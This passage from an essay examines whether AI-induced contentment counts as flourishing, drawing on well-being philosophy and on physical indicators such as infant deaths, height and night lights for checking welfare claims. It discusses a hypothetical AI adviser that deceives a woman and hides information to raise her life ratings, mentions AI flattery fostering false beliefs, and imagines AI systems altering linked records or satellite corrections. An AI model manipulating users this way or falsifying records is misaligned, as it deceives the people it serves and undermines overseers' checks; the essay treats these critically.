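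The details of the design seem to matter. In Luettgau's trial, people whose chatbot had personal information about them reported higher well-being weeks later than those whose chatbot had none. In Kirk's trial, people who spent the month discussing politics with AI ended it in slightly better emotional health than those who discussed their feelings. Developers can also reduce flattery. Myra Cheng, who studies flattery by AI at Stanford, worries that flattering advice will weaken people's social skills, but her team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, according to Stanford (2026). Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users authorise an AI system to hold them to their own long-term goals.

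Trials of conversations with AI also leave out much of what AI might do for people. If AI finds a cancer early or sorts out a family's debts, it improves people's lives whether or not they enjoyed talking to it.

### Telling a real benefit from induced contentment

Suppose researchers give 2,000 residents an AI adviser for a year, keep another 2,000 without one, and assign people to the groups at random. At the end, average life satisfaction is half a point higher among those with the adviser. The random assignment shows that the adviser caused the difference, but not whether it improved their lives or only changed how they judged them. Some extra measurements would help:

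| Measurement | If lives improved | If standards fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of an invented person's life | The same in both groups | Higher with the adviser |
| Reports from friends who have no adviser | Better | No better |
| Debts, untreated illness, time spent with others | Better | No better |

Researchers could ask people to rate the life of an invented person, such as Maria, who has a steady job and a bad back and sees her friends once a month. Everyone reads the same description, so if people with the adviser rate her life at 7.0 and the others rate it at 6.5, the adviser has probably changed how they use the scale. A half-point rise in their ratings of their own lives would then be weak evidence that those lives had improved. The test would miss an adviser that lowered what people expect for themselves without changing how they see Maria. In that case, researchers would have to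 rely on the participants' friends and records.

Researchers also need a comparison group to detect benefits that a before-and-after survey would miss. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app for American students, designed to test whether the app raised their well-being, protected it from decline, or both. If students usually get unhappier as exams approach, a steady score could mean that the app helped.

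Some results may be hard to classify as either a change in how people feel or an improvement in their lives. A therapist can help a grieving widower without changing his circumstances. His friends might see him eating properly and returning calls, while his bank balance stays the same. Whether such contentment is good for people even when nothing else improves is a philosophical question that the measurements can't settle.

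Researchers could tell participants afterwards exactly how the adviser influenced them and ask whether they approve. Objections would be informative, but approval is harder to interpret, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve too. Among the Claude users in Sharma's study who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, most still believed them and showed no regret.

All of this requires people who don't use the adviser. In a country where nearly everyone has one, the friends would have advisers too, and researchers could only ask volunteers to give theirs up, as Zhao's team did. Loneliness changed within two weeks in that study, but standards formed over five years might take much longer to change back, or might never do so.

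## Is engineered satisfaction a form of flourishing?

Imagine that researchers have traced exactly what an AI adviser did to a woman called Ruth. She has a dull job and a distant husband, and a year ago she rated her life at 5. Every evening since then, the adviser has told her that other people's jobs are duller and their marriages colder than they are. It has also stopped mentioning her friends' good news. Ruth now rates her life at 8 and feels cheerful most days, though her job and her marriage haven't changed.

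This is engineered satisfaction, contentment produced by changing a person's mind, standards or information rather than by improving her circumstances. Knowing how the adviser made Ruth content doesn't settle whether she is better off. That depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, and philosophers, who call this well-being, still disagree about it.

### What the main theories imply about Ruth

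Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Ruth feels better, so on their view she is better off, whatever the cause. They could still criticise the adviser, because Ruth might have been happier if she had changed jobs. And if her 8 means only that she rates her life more highly, and she feels no better from hour to hour, hedonists would see no improvement.

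Desire theorists think well-being consists in getting what one wants, but they disagree about which wants count. Derek Parfit argued that not all of them do. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and then supplies the drug for life. You now satisfy a strong desire every day, so if all desires counted, your life would have improved, which hardly anyone believes. An adviser could do something similar to Ruth by giving her wants that are easy to satisfy. Some desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they knew all the facts and had time to think, and a fully informed Ruth might want a divorce.

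Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, love, friendship and usually pleasure, are good for people whether or not they want them. Ruth has gained pleasure and lost some knowledge of her own situation, and she may be drifting away from her friends. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much each item counts, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

Life-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's well-being consists in her own judgment of her life as a whole. In the simplest version, Ruth is doing better because she thinks she is. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2025) argues that this is really a desire theory, since people can judge their lives as a whole only by comparing them with the lives they want. Few philosophers discuss the theory, but Plant notes that some social scientists prefer life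 satisfaction to other measures because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards. Ruth's case is awkward for them because the adviser changed her standards.

### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument that feeling good isn't enough comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected you to refuse. His argument can be set out in four steps:

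1. If only how a life feels from the inside matters to well-being, then life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life that feels less good.
2. Most people who consider the offer judge that they should refuse it.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to well-being, such as contact with reality.
4. So it is probably false that only how a life feels matters.

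Nozick suggested three things that might be missing. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people didn't build. In 1989 he added a case closer to Ruth's. An artist is proud of work that critics only pretend to admire, and is happy with a partner who has secret affairs and children who secretly detest their parent. Few of us would want such a life for our children, even if they never found out.

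Most people refuse the original offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Critics have therefore focused on the explanation in step 3.

### Do people value reality or what they are used to?

People tend to prefer what they already have. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap for free. About half should have swapped if they were choosing the item they liked more, but only about 10% did. The same preference might explain why people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, since doing so means giving up the only life they have known.

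Felipe De Brigard tested the idea by reversing the offer, telling students that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, the Monaco figure should have been much higher. But only 24 students answered each version, so the true figure for Monaco could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Leaving the machine might also have meant losing everyone they loved. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends his explanation and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

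Weijers tried to remove attachment to the status quo by asking students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Of 77 students, 54.5% thought the machine would be best for Boris. In a later summary, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributed about 16 points of the 40-point rise in support for the machine since Nozick's version to removing irrelevant worries from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality.

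Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two futures weren't equally pleasant, so someone could think that reality matters and still choose the machine for its much greater enjoyment. In Rowland's version both futures are equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because people who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 said they would have preferred to flip a coin. A better objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone who was 95% sure that only pleasure matters would choose it in case they were wrong.

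Together, the experiments suggest that most people give reality some weight but would trade a lot of it for enjoyment. Part of what they value in reality may be their family and friends. When Weijers later offered a machine to 140 American adults recruited online, 42% said they should accept. Among another 101 who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should.

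Ruth's case may be closer to taking a pill than to entering an experience machine, since her adviser didn't put her in a tank. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) offered people such a pill as an alternative to the machine. It would make them feel wonderful without changing what they perceived, and 53% accepted it, compared with 29% for the machine. Many people who object to a false world may therefore object less to feelings that don't fit the real one. Ruth's case involves some of both problems, because her adviser improved her mood partly by telling her things that were false.

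### Wanting something and benefiting from it

Even if everyone refused the machine because they valued reality, this would show what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) points out that getting what you want can lead to misery. It can also make no difference to anyone's well-being, as when a wish comes true after the person has died and affects nobody else. Most people also value wealth, but that doesn't make wealth good in itself.

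Nozick had anticipated this. He wrote that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. The case of the deceived artist helps him, because people are judging how good a life is rather than choosing which life to live. But they may still be judging something other than the artist's well-being. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer real lives on moral grounds, because people in them do some good for others. A hedonist can accept that a deceived life is less admirable or less useful and still deny that it is worse for the person living it.

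The experience machine therefore gives some evidence against hedonism but doesn't refute it. It supports a firmer conclusion about measurement. Everyone in the machine would sincerely report a wonderful life, so anyone who thinks reality matters at all can't measure flourishing by self-reports alone.

### Satisfaction that is informed and one's own

L. W. Sumner tried to treat people as the authorities on their own lives without accepting every report of satisfaction as proof of well-being. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (Sumner, 1996), he argued that well-being is authentic happiness, which requires a person's satisfaction to be informed and autonomous.

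Satisfaction fails the information test if it would disappear once the person learned more. Someone who is happily unaware that their partner is unfaithful, and would be devastated to find out, isn't doing well. But if they wouldn't mind, their ignorance doesn't matter. To apply the test to Ruth, someone could tell her how other people really live. If her rating fell back to 5, her satisfaction would fail the test.

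An adviser could pass this test by changing what Ruth cares about. If it had spent the year convincing her that affection is overrated, she could learn everything about her friends' happy marriages and still say 8. This is why Sumner also requires autonomy, meaning that Ruth must judge her life by her own standards and not by ones that result from manipulation.

It is hard to say when a person's standards are their own. Nobody chooses their first values, because parents, teachers and neighbours supply them before a child can evaluate them. Adults can examine those values later, but only by using other values acquired in much the same way. If any outside influence made values inauthentic, nobody would have authentic ones.

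Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that a preference is authentic as long as it has no covert explanation. Preferences that come from an ordinary upbringing can meet this condition, since a woman may know that she loves music because her father played the piano. Ruth's new view of marriage doesn't meet it if the adviser hid its purpose from her. But openness isn't always enough, because some people are so used to being controlled that nobody needs to hide the control from them.

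Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Sumner's autonomy test, which examines the social origins of people's values, can't correct all the values that need correcting. A man who grew up on a remote farm and never had a friend might see no point in friendship, even though nobody manipulated him into thinking so. His satisfaction might pass both of Sumner's tests, but he may still be missing something good.

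### Learning to want less

The farmer has what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to poor or restricted options. The social theorist Jon Elster explained the idea in 1983 with Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't reach them, his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster distinguished this change of mind, which the fox doesn't notice, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

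Amartya Sen, who later helped lead the commission that recommended official well-being surveys, applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't get, so their contentment can hide how badly off they are. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The figures can't show whether the widows felt well or had learned not to complain.

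Martha Nussbaum described a woman in Kerala who had carried bricks for decades. She earned less than the men and had no hope of promotion, but she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee everyone certain opportunities, including health, education and a say in politics, even if some people don't ask for them. People could still decide not to use them.

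The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders can easily take this too far. A woman who eats last and least may know she is hungry and do it anyway to keep the protection of her husband's family. An aid worker who decides that hardship has warped her preferences is treating a sensible compromise as a failure to think. Khader would question a preference only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. She wants outsiders to find this out by talking with the people concerned.

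Her warning matters even more where officials use AI to interpret surveys. Sen's argument is a reason to doubt contentment under hardship, not complaints. But a ministry with the authority to decide whose answers were genuine could just as easily conclude that unhappy residents had been misled.

### Reaching the top of the scale by changing one's mind

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues against the idea that people decide what makes their own lives go well. If they did, anyone could have a perfect life just by deciding that theirs is perfect. Plant calls this the automaximisation objection.

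The later paper adds that if your own verdict settled how well your life was going, your well-being would be absurdly changeable. Suppose that yesterday you thought the only thing that mattered was having studied some philosophy, which you have, and today you think it is being King of England, which you aren't. Your well-being would have fallen overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest, although only your opinion had changed. Plant argues that you should instead judge that your life is going well because it is, just as you should believe that you are tall because you are.

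Plant doubts that defenders can help their case by adding conditions. A person could be fully informed and free from manipulation, and still decide that life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France. Defenders could also require the verdict to be sincere. In an earlier version of the paper, Plant (2023) replies with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that homosexuality is wrong, though he wishes he could. If his sincere verdict is final, his life is going badly, and his wish to judge it differently makes no difference.

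A more practical defence is that people can't change their sincere verdicts on their lives at will. That is mostly true, so a nation is unlikely to reach a score of 10 just by deciding to. But an adviser who talked with Ruth every day for a year might change her verdict even though she couldn't change it herself. A government that cared only about verdicts would have no reason to object, and might find this cheaper than raising incomes.

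Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, thinks it escapes the objection because wishing to be happy doesn't make people happy. A commenter in the online discussion of *Life satisfaction and its discontents* replied that altering the brain could maximize satisfaction in any circumstances, and that this is equally a problem for hedonism. The commenter seems right, since hedonism escapes the objection only as long as nobody can reliably produce pleasure directly. Objective-list theories hold up better, because no change to Ruth's brain could give her a friend. But a change could make her believe she had one, and she would then answer a survey as if she did.

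Plant also objects that babies and many animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so if well-being consisted in such judgements, nothing could be good or bad for them. On that view, setting fire to a dog would not make it worse off. Life satisfaction surveys similarly leave out small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities, so a country could treat both groups terribly without lowering its score much. Plant still thinks the surveys are useful, as long as nobody treats them as the ideal measure.

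### Antidepressants, conversion and a drug in the coffee

If engineered satisfaction is sometimes bad for people, there should be some way to distinguish it from the many acceptable ways of changing how people feel. Familiar cases pose problems for all the obvious tests.

An objection to every influence that bypasses a person's reasoning would also apply to antidepressants, which act on the brain and not through argument. But a patient who takes them knowingly may reason better afterwards, because depression had made everything look hopeless. She can still notice when something goes wrong in her life.

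Now suppose her husband secretly puts the same drug in her coffee. Her mood and her survey answers could be exactly the same. A hedonist would say that he has wronged her but also benefited her. On Sumner's view, her new satisfaction isn't yet fully her own. But if she found out, was furious, stopped taking the drug and later chose to go back on it, it would be hard to deny that the resulting contentment was hers. She would have to come off the drug before making that choice, because her approval while still on it would prove as little as that of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

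Lowering people's standards can't be the problem in itself either. Some people meditate to want less and can end up, like Ruth, more satisfied with an unchanged life. They chose the practice, know what it is meant to do and can stop. Elster's distinction between the fox and the Stoic fits this case well.

A therapist can make a client more satisfied with her life by helping her realise that her colleagues don't hate her. A therapist who persuades her of something false, such as that all husbands hit their wives, might raise her satisfaction just as much. The methods could be almost identical, so to tell the cases apart, an observer would need to know whether the new beliefs were true.

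Religious conversion is harder to judge because it can change the very values a person would use to evaluate it. Nobody can fully know beforehand what it will be like to believe, so fully informed consent may be impossible. Suppose two converts both rate their lives at 9. One read widely, argued with friends and could leave at any time. The other joined a group that cut her off from her family and controlled what she read. Both are sincerely glad they converted. The first convert's satisfaction is more trustworthy because of how she reached it and because she could still change her mind.

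No single test handles all these cases. Consent, true information and freedom to leave each count in favour of a change, and Ruth's adviser fails at least on information. It is less clear whether she consented. She may have agreed a year ago to let it "support her well-being", but most people would take that as permission to recommend a walk, not to mislead her about marriage.

### What a metric would have to record

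Each theory makes different facts relevant, and Ruth's score leaves most of them out:

| Theory | What a metric would have to record | What Ruth's 8 doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How people feel from day to day, over long periods | Whether she feels better or only rates her life higher |
| Informed-desire theory | What people would want if they knew the facts, and whether they have it | That she might want to leave her husband |
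| Objective list | Knowledge, friendship and other goods, checked against the world | That she has false beliefs and sees less of her friends |
| Simple life satisfaction | Each person's sincere verdict | Nothing, if she means by 8 what she meant before |
| Authentic happiness | The verdict, what the person knows and how she came by her standards | That the adviser misled her |

A score could be enough only on the simplest life-satisfaction theory, which is the one most exposed to Plant's objections. On the other theories, two people with the same score can be in very different positions. Suppose Ruth's neighbour's score also rose from 5 to 8, after a therapist helped her overcome a groundless fear of her colleagues. A survey would record the same rise for both women because it doesn't ask why their satisfaction changed.

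Questions about influence would help only with influence that people know about, and Ruth doesn't know what the adviser left out. Researchers could tell her and then ask her to rate her life again. If her rating fell from 8 to 5.5, up to 2.5 points of her 3-point gain might have depended on her ignorance. The true figure would probably be lower, since learning that an adviser has misled you for a year is upsetting in itself. If the adviser had also changed her values, she might still answer 8 after hearing everything. To judge that answer, the researchers would need a record of what she wanted before the conversations began, what she agreed to and what the adviser told her.

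## Can deaths, body height and other physical traces expose false claims of welfare?

Ruth's adviser raised her rating of her own life by changing what she believed and what she compared herself with. It couldn't have changed her height or the number of graves in her town that way. Economists and demographers have long used such physical facts to check what governments claim about living standards. But these facts cover much less than the claims do, and people have found ways to tamper with most of them.

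### What makes an indicator hard to fake

An indicator is hard to fake when falsifying it takes much more effort than reporting it truthfully. Deaths often qualify because several people learn of each one, whereas a government might need only one obedient analyst to change a survey average. Suppose a government wants to hide the deaths of 100 babies, and a different parent, midwife, registrar and gravedigger know about each death. If each of these 400 people has a 99% chance of keeping quiet and they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^400, or about 2%.

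That calculation fails if the witnesses are not independent. If one ministry employs the midwife, the registrar and the gravedigger, and punishes them for reporting bad news, it may be able to silence most of them with one order.

Height is hard to fake for other reasons. An adult's height depends largely on nutrition and illness before the age of about four, which nobody can change afterwards. Researchers can check it with just a tape measure, even decades later under a different government. A government that wants taller children has few options besides feeding them better and keeping them healthy, which would really improve their welfare. But adult height shows the effects of early deprivation only years later, so it can't provide an early warning.

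### Soviet infant deaths

In a 1967 speech, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called life expectancy a summary of "all that is being done for man" and said it had reached 70 years. It had begun to fall two years earlier. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) shows how the Central Statistical Administration kept publishing Brezhnev's figure. Its tables normally covered two years, and those for 1969–70 and 1970–71 gave 69.34 and 69.4, which round to 69. It therefore published a figure of 70 for the twelve months from mid-1970 to mid-1971, and later 69.50 for the four years from 1968 to 1971, which rounds to 70. By choosing the period, the agency could report 70 without falsifying the number of deaths.

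According to Lovett, in *Turning Science into Fiction?*, infant mortality (the number of babies per 1,000 live births who die before their first birthday) fell from 35.3 in 1960 to 22.9 in 1971, then climbed to 31.1 in 1976. The agency stopped publishing the rate while it was rising. For years its yearbook repeated that only 3.2% of newborns died before the age of five. Since 3.1% died in their first year, that would mean only one child in a thousand died over the next four years, which is hard to believe.

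In an interview in Sur, *Llega la caída final de Occidente*, the French scholar Emmanuel Todd recalls that Soviet infant mortality rose between 1970 and 1974 and that the state stopped publishing the figures. He inferred from this that the regime had no future. His 1976 book predicted that the Soviet Union would dissolve "in ten, twenty or thirty years", as quoted in Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*, and it did so in 1991.

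Todd was right to treat the missing figures as evidence. Tolts found that regional offices published death rates by age only where the situation was good by Soviet standards, as in Belorussia and the Baltic republics. Suppose an office publishes 90% of its good figures and 20% of its bad ones. A bad figure is then eight times as likely to be missing as a good one. But governments also withhold figures for other reasons. The Soviet military suppressed data on the population's age structure, and even on the sex of newborns, because it considered them strategic. According to Arts & Opinion, Russia has again classified statistics on births and deaths, after a decline in its birth rate.

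Outsiders could reconstruct much of the rise in Soviet infant mortality from reports the Soviets themselves had released. Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach documented it from the West using such reports, as Nick Eberstadt noted in a 1981 review in The New York Review of Books. Feshbach thought the rate could be as high as 40 deaths per 1,000 live births, after allowing for the roughly 14% of infant deaths that Soviet totals left out. The official figures that emerged later peaked at about 31, or about 36 with the same allowance.

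Todd's success makes the rise in infant mortality seem more certain than it is. The official count left out very small and premature babies who died within a week of birth. Under such a definition, slightly better registration could raise the reported rate a lot, and *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, by Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver, argues that the evidence for a real increase is weak. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that infant mortality rose by 36% while the death rate among children aged one to four fell by 5%. Todd may have correctly predicted the collapse partly because officials had become better at recording infant deaths.

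Brainerd (2007), in *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*, tested that explanation with archival regional records. If better registration caused the whole rise, regions that had registered nearly every birth and death for decades should have seen no increase. But infant mortality rose by 14% in Moscow between 1971 and 1975, and by nearly 60% in Khabarovsk in the Far East. In other places, including the region around Leningrad, it fell. Brainerd accepts that this evidence doesn't fully settle the question, but it makes it unlikely that better registration explains the whole rise.

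The archives also show that checking whether records agree can miss false reports. Brainerd found that regional deaths almost always added up to the published totals, and concluded that nobody had systematically misreported them at the regional level. Lovett reports that a whole network of hospitals obscured infant deaths before the figures reached any statistical office. Both can be true, because the regional figures would still add up to the published totals if the hospital reports behind them were false.

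Secrecy also harmed the government. Blum (2018), in *Politiques du secret et inefficacité politique*, argues that it left Soviet politicians uninformed about rising mortality, so they didn't know they needed to respond.

### Tall children under a government that lied

Honest measurements of height do not expose the official Soviet claims of welfare as false. Brainerd compared Soviet children with American growth charts, on which a child at the 50th percentile is taller than half of well-nourished American children of the same age. Between about 1945 and 1969, the Soviet average rose from roughly the 10th percentile to the 40th. Men born in Russia around 1970 grew to about 177 cm, the same as American men. Researchers measured many of these adults in 1994, three years after the Soviet state ended, so its officials could not have altered the results.

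Living standards, at least for children, must therefore have improved greatly while the government was publishing unreliable economic figures. The gains in height stopped around 1970. Ten-year-old boys in Moscow had reached the 50th percentile, but by 1981 they had fallen to the 31st. Estimated national income per person still grew by about 2% a year in the 1970s, so heights support the official account for the first postwar decades but cast doubt on it after that.

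It can be difficult to tell when the harm occurred. Seven-year-old boys in Leningrad averaged 117.2 cm if they were born in 1929 but only 109.7 cm if they were born in 1938, which Brainerd takes as a sign that Stalin's rapid industrialisation damaged children's health. But the later group turned seven in 1945, after the German siege, in which about 750,000 of the city's civilians starved to death. Hunger during the siege could explain much or all of the difference.

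Average height can rise even during a disaster. Moscow children born in 1943 were taller for their age than those born in 1941, at the 22nd percentile instead of the 12th, although the average city dweller's daily food had dropped from 3,370 calories in 1940 to 2,555 in 1942. Rationing may have shared the food more equally, or children may have caught up after the war. The smallest and weakest children may also have died, which would have raised the average height of the survivors. Some Soviet researchers also raised the averages by excluding children who seemed poorly nourished.

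Heights also leave out most of what people feared under Stalin, since a child could grow well even after the police had taken her father away. The postwar improvement began in years that included another famine, which killed about a million people, and a new round of repression.

The two Koreas offer a better comparison, because their people lived in one country until 1945. North Koreans who grew up after the division are shorter on average than South Koreans, and genes are unlikely to explain a gap that opened so quickly. The gap makes the North's claims of plenty hard to believe. But foreigners have mostly had to measure refugees, who may have been hungrier than the people who stayed.

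### When the sample changes

The same problem of who gets measured may have misled economists about the United States. Americans apparently got shorter while their economy modernised between the 1830s and the 1890s, and the decline began before the Civil War. Researchers call this the industrialisation puzzle, because people who earned more could presumably buy more food. Most have blamed unhealthy conditions in factories and growing cities. If they are right, height data revealed harm from growth that income figures missed.

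Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, suspect the decline may not have happened. Armies and prisons recorded the heights, and the men they measured were not typical. Suppose half of a country's men grew up poor and average 168 cm, while the other half average 174 cm. If army volunteers come equally from both groups, they average 171 cm. Then the economy booms, better-off men find better jobs, and 80% of volunteers come from the poorer group. The volunteers' average height drops to 169.2 cm, although no one has become shorter.

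Grown men born in the same year should have the same average height whether the army measures them in 1850 or 1855. If the averages differ, different kinds of men are probably joining up. In *Caveat Lector*, Bodenhorn and colleagues tested samples of prisoners, freed slaves and college students, and found signs of selection in every one. They also reviewed more than 150 studies and found falling heights mainly in samples that people chose to enter or were selected for, rather than in samples of whole populations.

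These results show that the samples are unreliable, but they don't establish that heights stayed the same. John Komlos and Brian A'Hearn defended the older view, and Bodenhorn and colleagues answered them in *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* (2019). Some estimates also show American life expectancy falling during the period, and changes in who joined the army can't explain a rise in deaths among everyone else. A real change is more likely when two measures with different weaknesses move together, but neither set of nineteenth-century records is good enough to settle this dispute.

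### Moving a death to another column

Relabeling a death is usually easier than hiding it. Official COVID-19 tolls, for example, depended on how many people a country tested. Excess deaths don't depend on the recorded cause. Statisticians estimate how many people would normally have died in that period and subtract that from the number who did. If a city normally has 1,000 deaths in a month and now has 1,600, the excess is 600. If doctors attributed 150 deaths to COVID-19, the other 450 need an explanation, such as missed infections or heart patients who stayed away from hospital.

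The WHO used this method to estimate a worldwide toll about three times the reported one. But someone has to decide how many deaths are normal, and that number rises every year in a country with an ageing population. Where death registers are incomplete, statisticians also have to fill the gaps with models, so the method is least reliable in many of the places where it is most needed.

Some deaths never enter a register. In 2010 Japanese officials found that family registers still listed more than 230,000 people aged 100 or over whom nobody could locate. Most had presumably died or emigrated long before. Many claims of extreme old age depend on a single birth record, and a family still collecting a dead grandfather's pension has a reason not to correct the records. Japan does have very long-lived people, but a few errors matter most at the oldest ages, because so few genuine cases exist.

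Cuba's infant mortality is the most disputed case. The official rate fell from 38.7 per 1,000 live births in 1970 to 4.0 in 2018, lower than in many rich countries, according to OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba?* Berdine, Geloso and Powell, in *Cuban infant mortality and longevity*, attribute part of the low rate to manipulation. Cuban doctors face penalties for missing health targets. They could lower the rate by recording babies who died soon after birth as late fetal deaths (deaths in the womb near the end of pregnancy), which infant mortality excludes.

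The evidence is the ratio of late fetal deaths to deaths in the first week of life. The two have many of the same causes, so they tend to rise and fall together. The ratio was close to six in Cuba, compared with between 1.04 and 3.03 in the other countries with available data.

To see what this implies, suppose a country records 12 late fetal deaths and 2 first-week deaths per 1,000 births, 14 in all. If the true ratio is 3.03, the number of first-week deaths should be

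14 / (1 + 3.03) ≈ 3.5

and if the true ratio is 1.04, it should be about 6.9. Infant mortality would then be between 1.5 and 4.9 higher than the official rate. The economist Roberto Gonzalez made a correction of this kind for 2004 and raised Cuba's rate from the official 5.79 to between 7.45 and 11.16. Even the highest of these is less than a third of the official rate for 1970, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

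A high ratio can also have innocent explanations. Over 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have an ultrasound scan of the baby's heart, and many end the pregnancy if it reveals a serious defect, according to *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries*. This prevents some deaths in the first week. In the example above, if screening prevented one such death per 1,000 births, the ratio without screening would have been 12 to 3, or 4, which is much closer to the normal range but still outside it. The normal range is also uncertain. Countries define fetal deaths differently, which limits comparisons between them, according to *Recalculation of the late fetal death rate in Mexico, 2013–2023* (Lara Lona, Buekens and colleagues, 2026).

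Cuban hospitals autopsy every infant who dies. An independent pathologist could often tell whether a supposedly stillborn baby had breathed, so checking a random sample of these cases might resolve the dispute. But outsiders would need access to the bodies or the original records.

OnCuba News' *Infant mortality, the problem beyond the rate* reports that the official rate has since risen, reaching 7.5 in 2022. A government that could publish any figure it liked would be unlikely to have published that one. Relabelling can lower the rate by a few deaths per 1,000, but hiding a large deterioration would require doctors to relabel more deaths every year, which would make the ratio look even stranger.

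*Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health* (Gonzalez and Gilleskie, 2017) suggests counting infant and late fetal deaths together, so that recording one as the other leaves the total unchanged. Doctors could still try to pass off a late fetal death as an earlier miscarriage, which the total excludes, but a pregnancy near its end is harder to disguise.

### Lights at night

Researchers can use satellite images to check claims about economic growth without relying on local records. People use more light at night as they get richer. VOA (2022) gives the example of the Korean peninsula, where the South is brightly lit and the North, whose economy is about one-sixtieth the size, is mostly dark.

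Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this link to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their growth. Suppose that in democracies, reported GDP typically grows by 3% when night-time light grows by 10%. If autocracies report 4% for the same increase in light, either light and GDP are related differently there or their governments are inflating the figure. Martinez found a gap of this kind and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A country that grows by 2% a year would then report 2.7%, and after twenty years its reported GDP would be about 15% too high.

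Autocracies differ from democracies in other ways that could affect the comparison. An early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, considered economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, but none of them explained the gap. Stronger evidence is that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Street lighting probably does not change with the election calendar, so it is unlikely to explain the larger gap before elections.

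The 35% is an average, so it doesn't show whether any particular government exaggerated. It also assumes that democracies report honestly. If they exaggerate too, the true figure for autocracies is higher. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes the lights as largely immune to manipulation, which was probably true while few governments knew that anyone was comparing them with GDP. Now that governments know, an official could keep the floodlights on in empty stadiums, which costs far less than making a country richer. Light may therefore become a less reliable test of new claims, though it is still a good test of old ones.

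### Would these checks work against capable AI?

In the imagined country, where life satisfaction rose from 6.5 to 8.0 in five years, adult heights would not help to check the increase, because most adults had stopped growing before the AI systems arrived. Small children might be growing better, and death rates would respond within months. But the AI systems that run the clinics also help the statistical office. If the same software writes the hospital record, registers the death and books the burial, these records are no longer made independently, and changing one program could change them all at once.

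Satellite data on night-time lights have a similar weakness. Someone has to correct the images for cloud and moonlight, and an AI system that made those corrections could make a province look brighter than it is. A foreign agency with its own satellite and software would provide a check, unless it used the same AI.

People can still inspect physical evidence in person. Suppose a death register omits 5% of deaths, and a few auditors with notebooks choose 100 recent graves at random and look up each name in the register. The chance that they find at least one name missing is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. To pass this audit, a forger would have to control the cemetery or know which graves the auditors would choose.

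Even accurate measurements wouldn't be enough to show that people were living well. AI-run clinics could prevent nearly all early deaths in a country where people were lonely, bored or afraid to speak. In the past, low death rates were some evidence of decent treatment because a government that neglected its people usually neglected their health too. Cheap and excellent medicine would weaken that connection.

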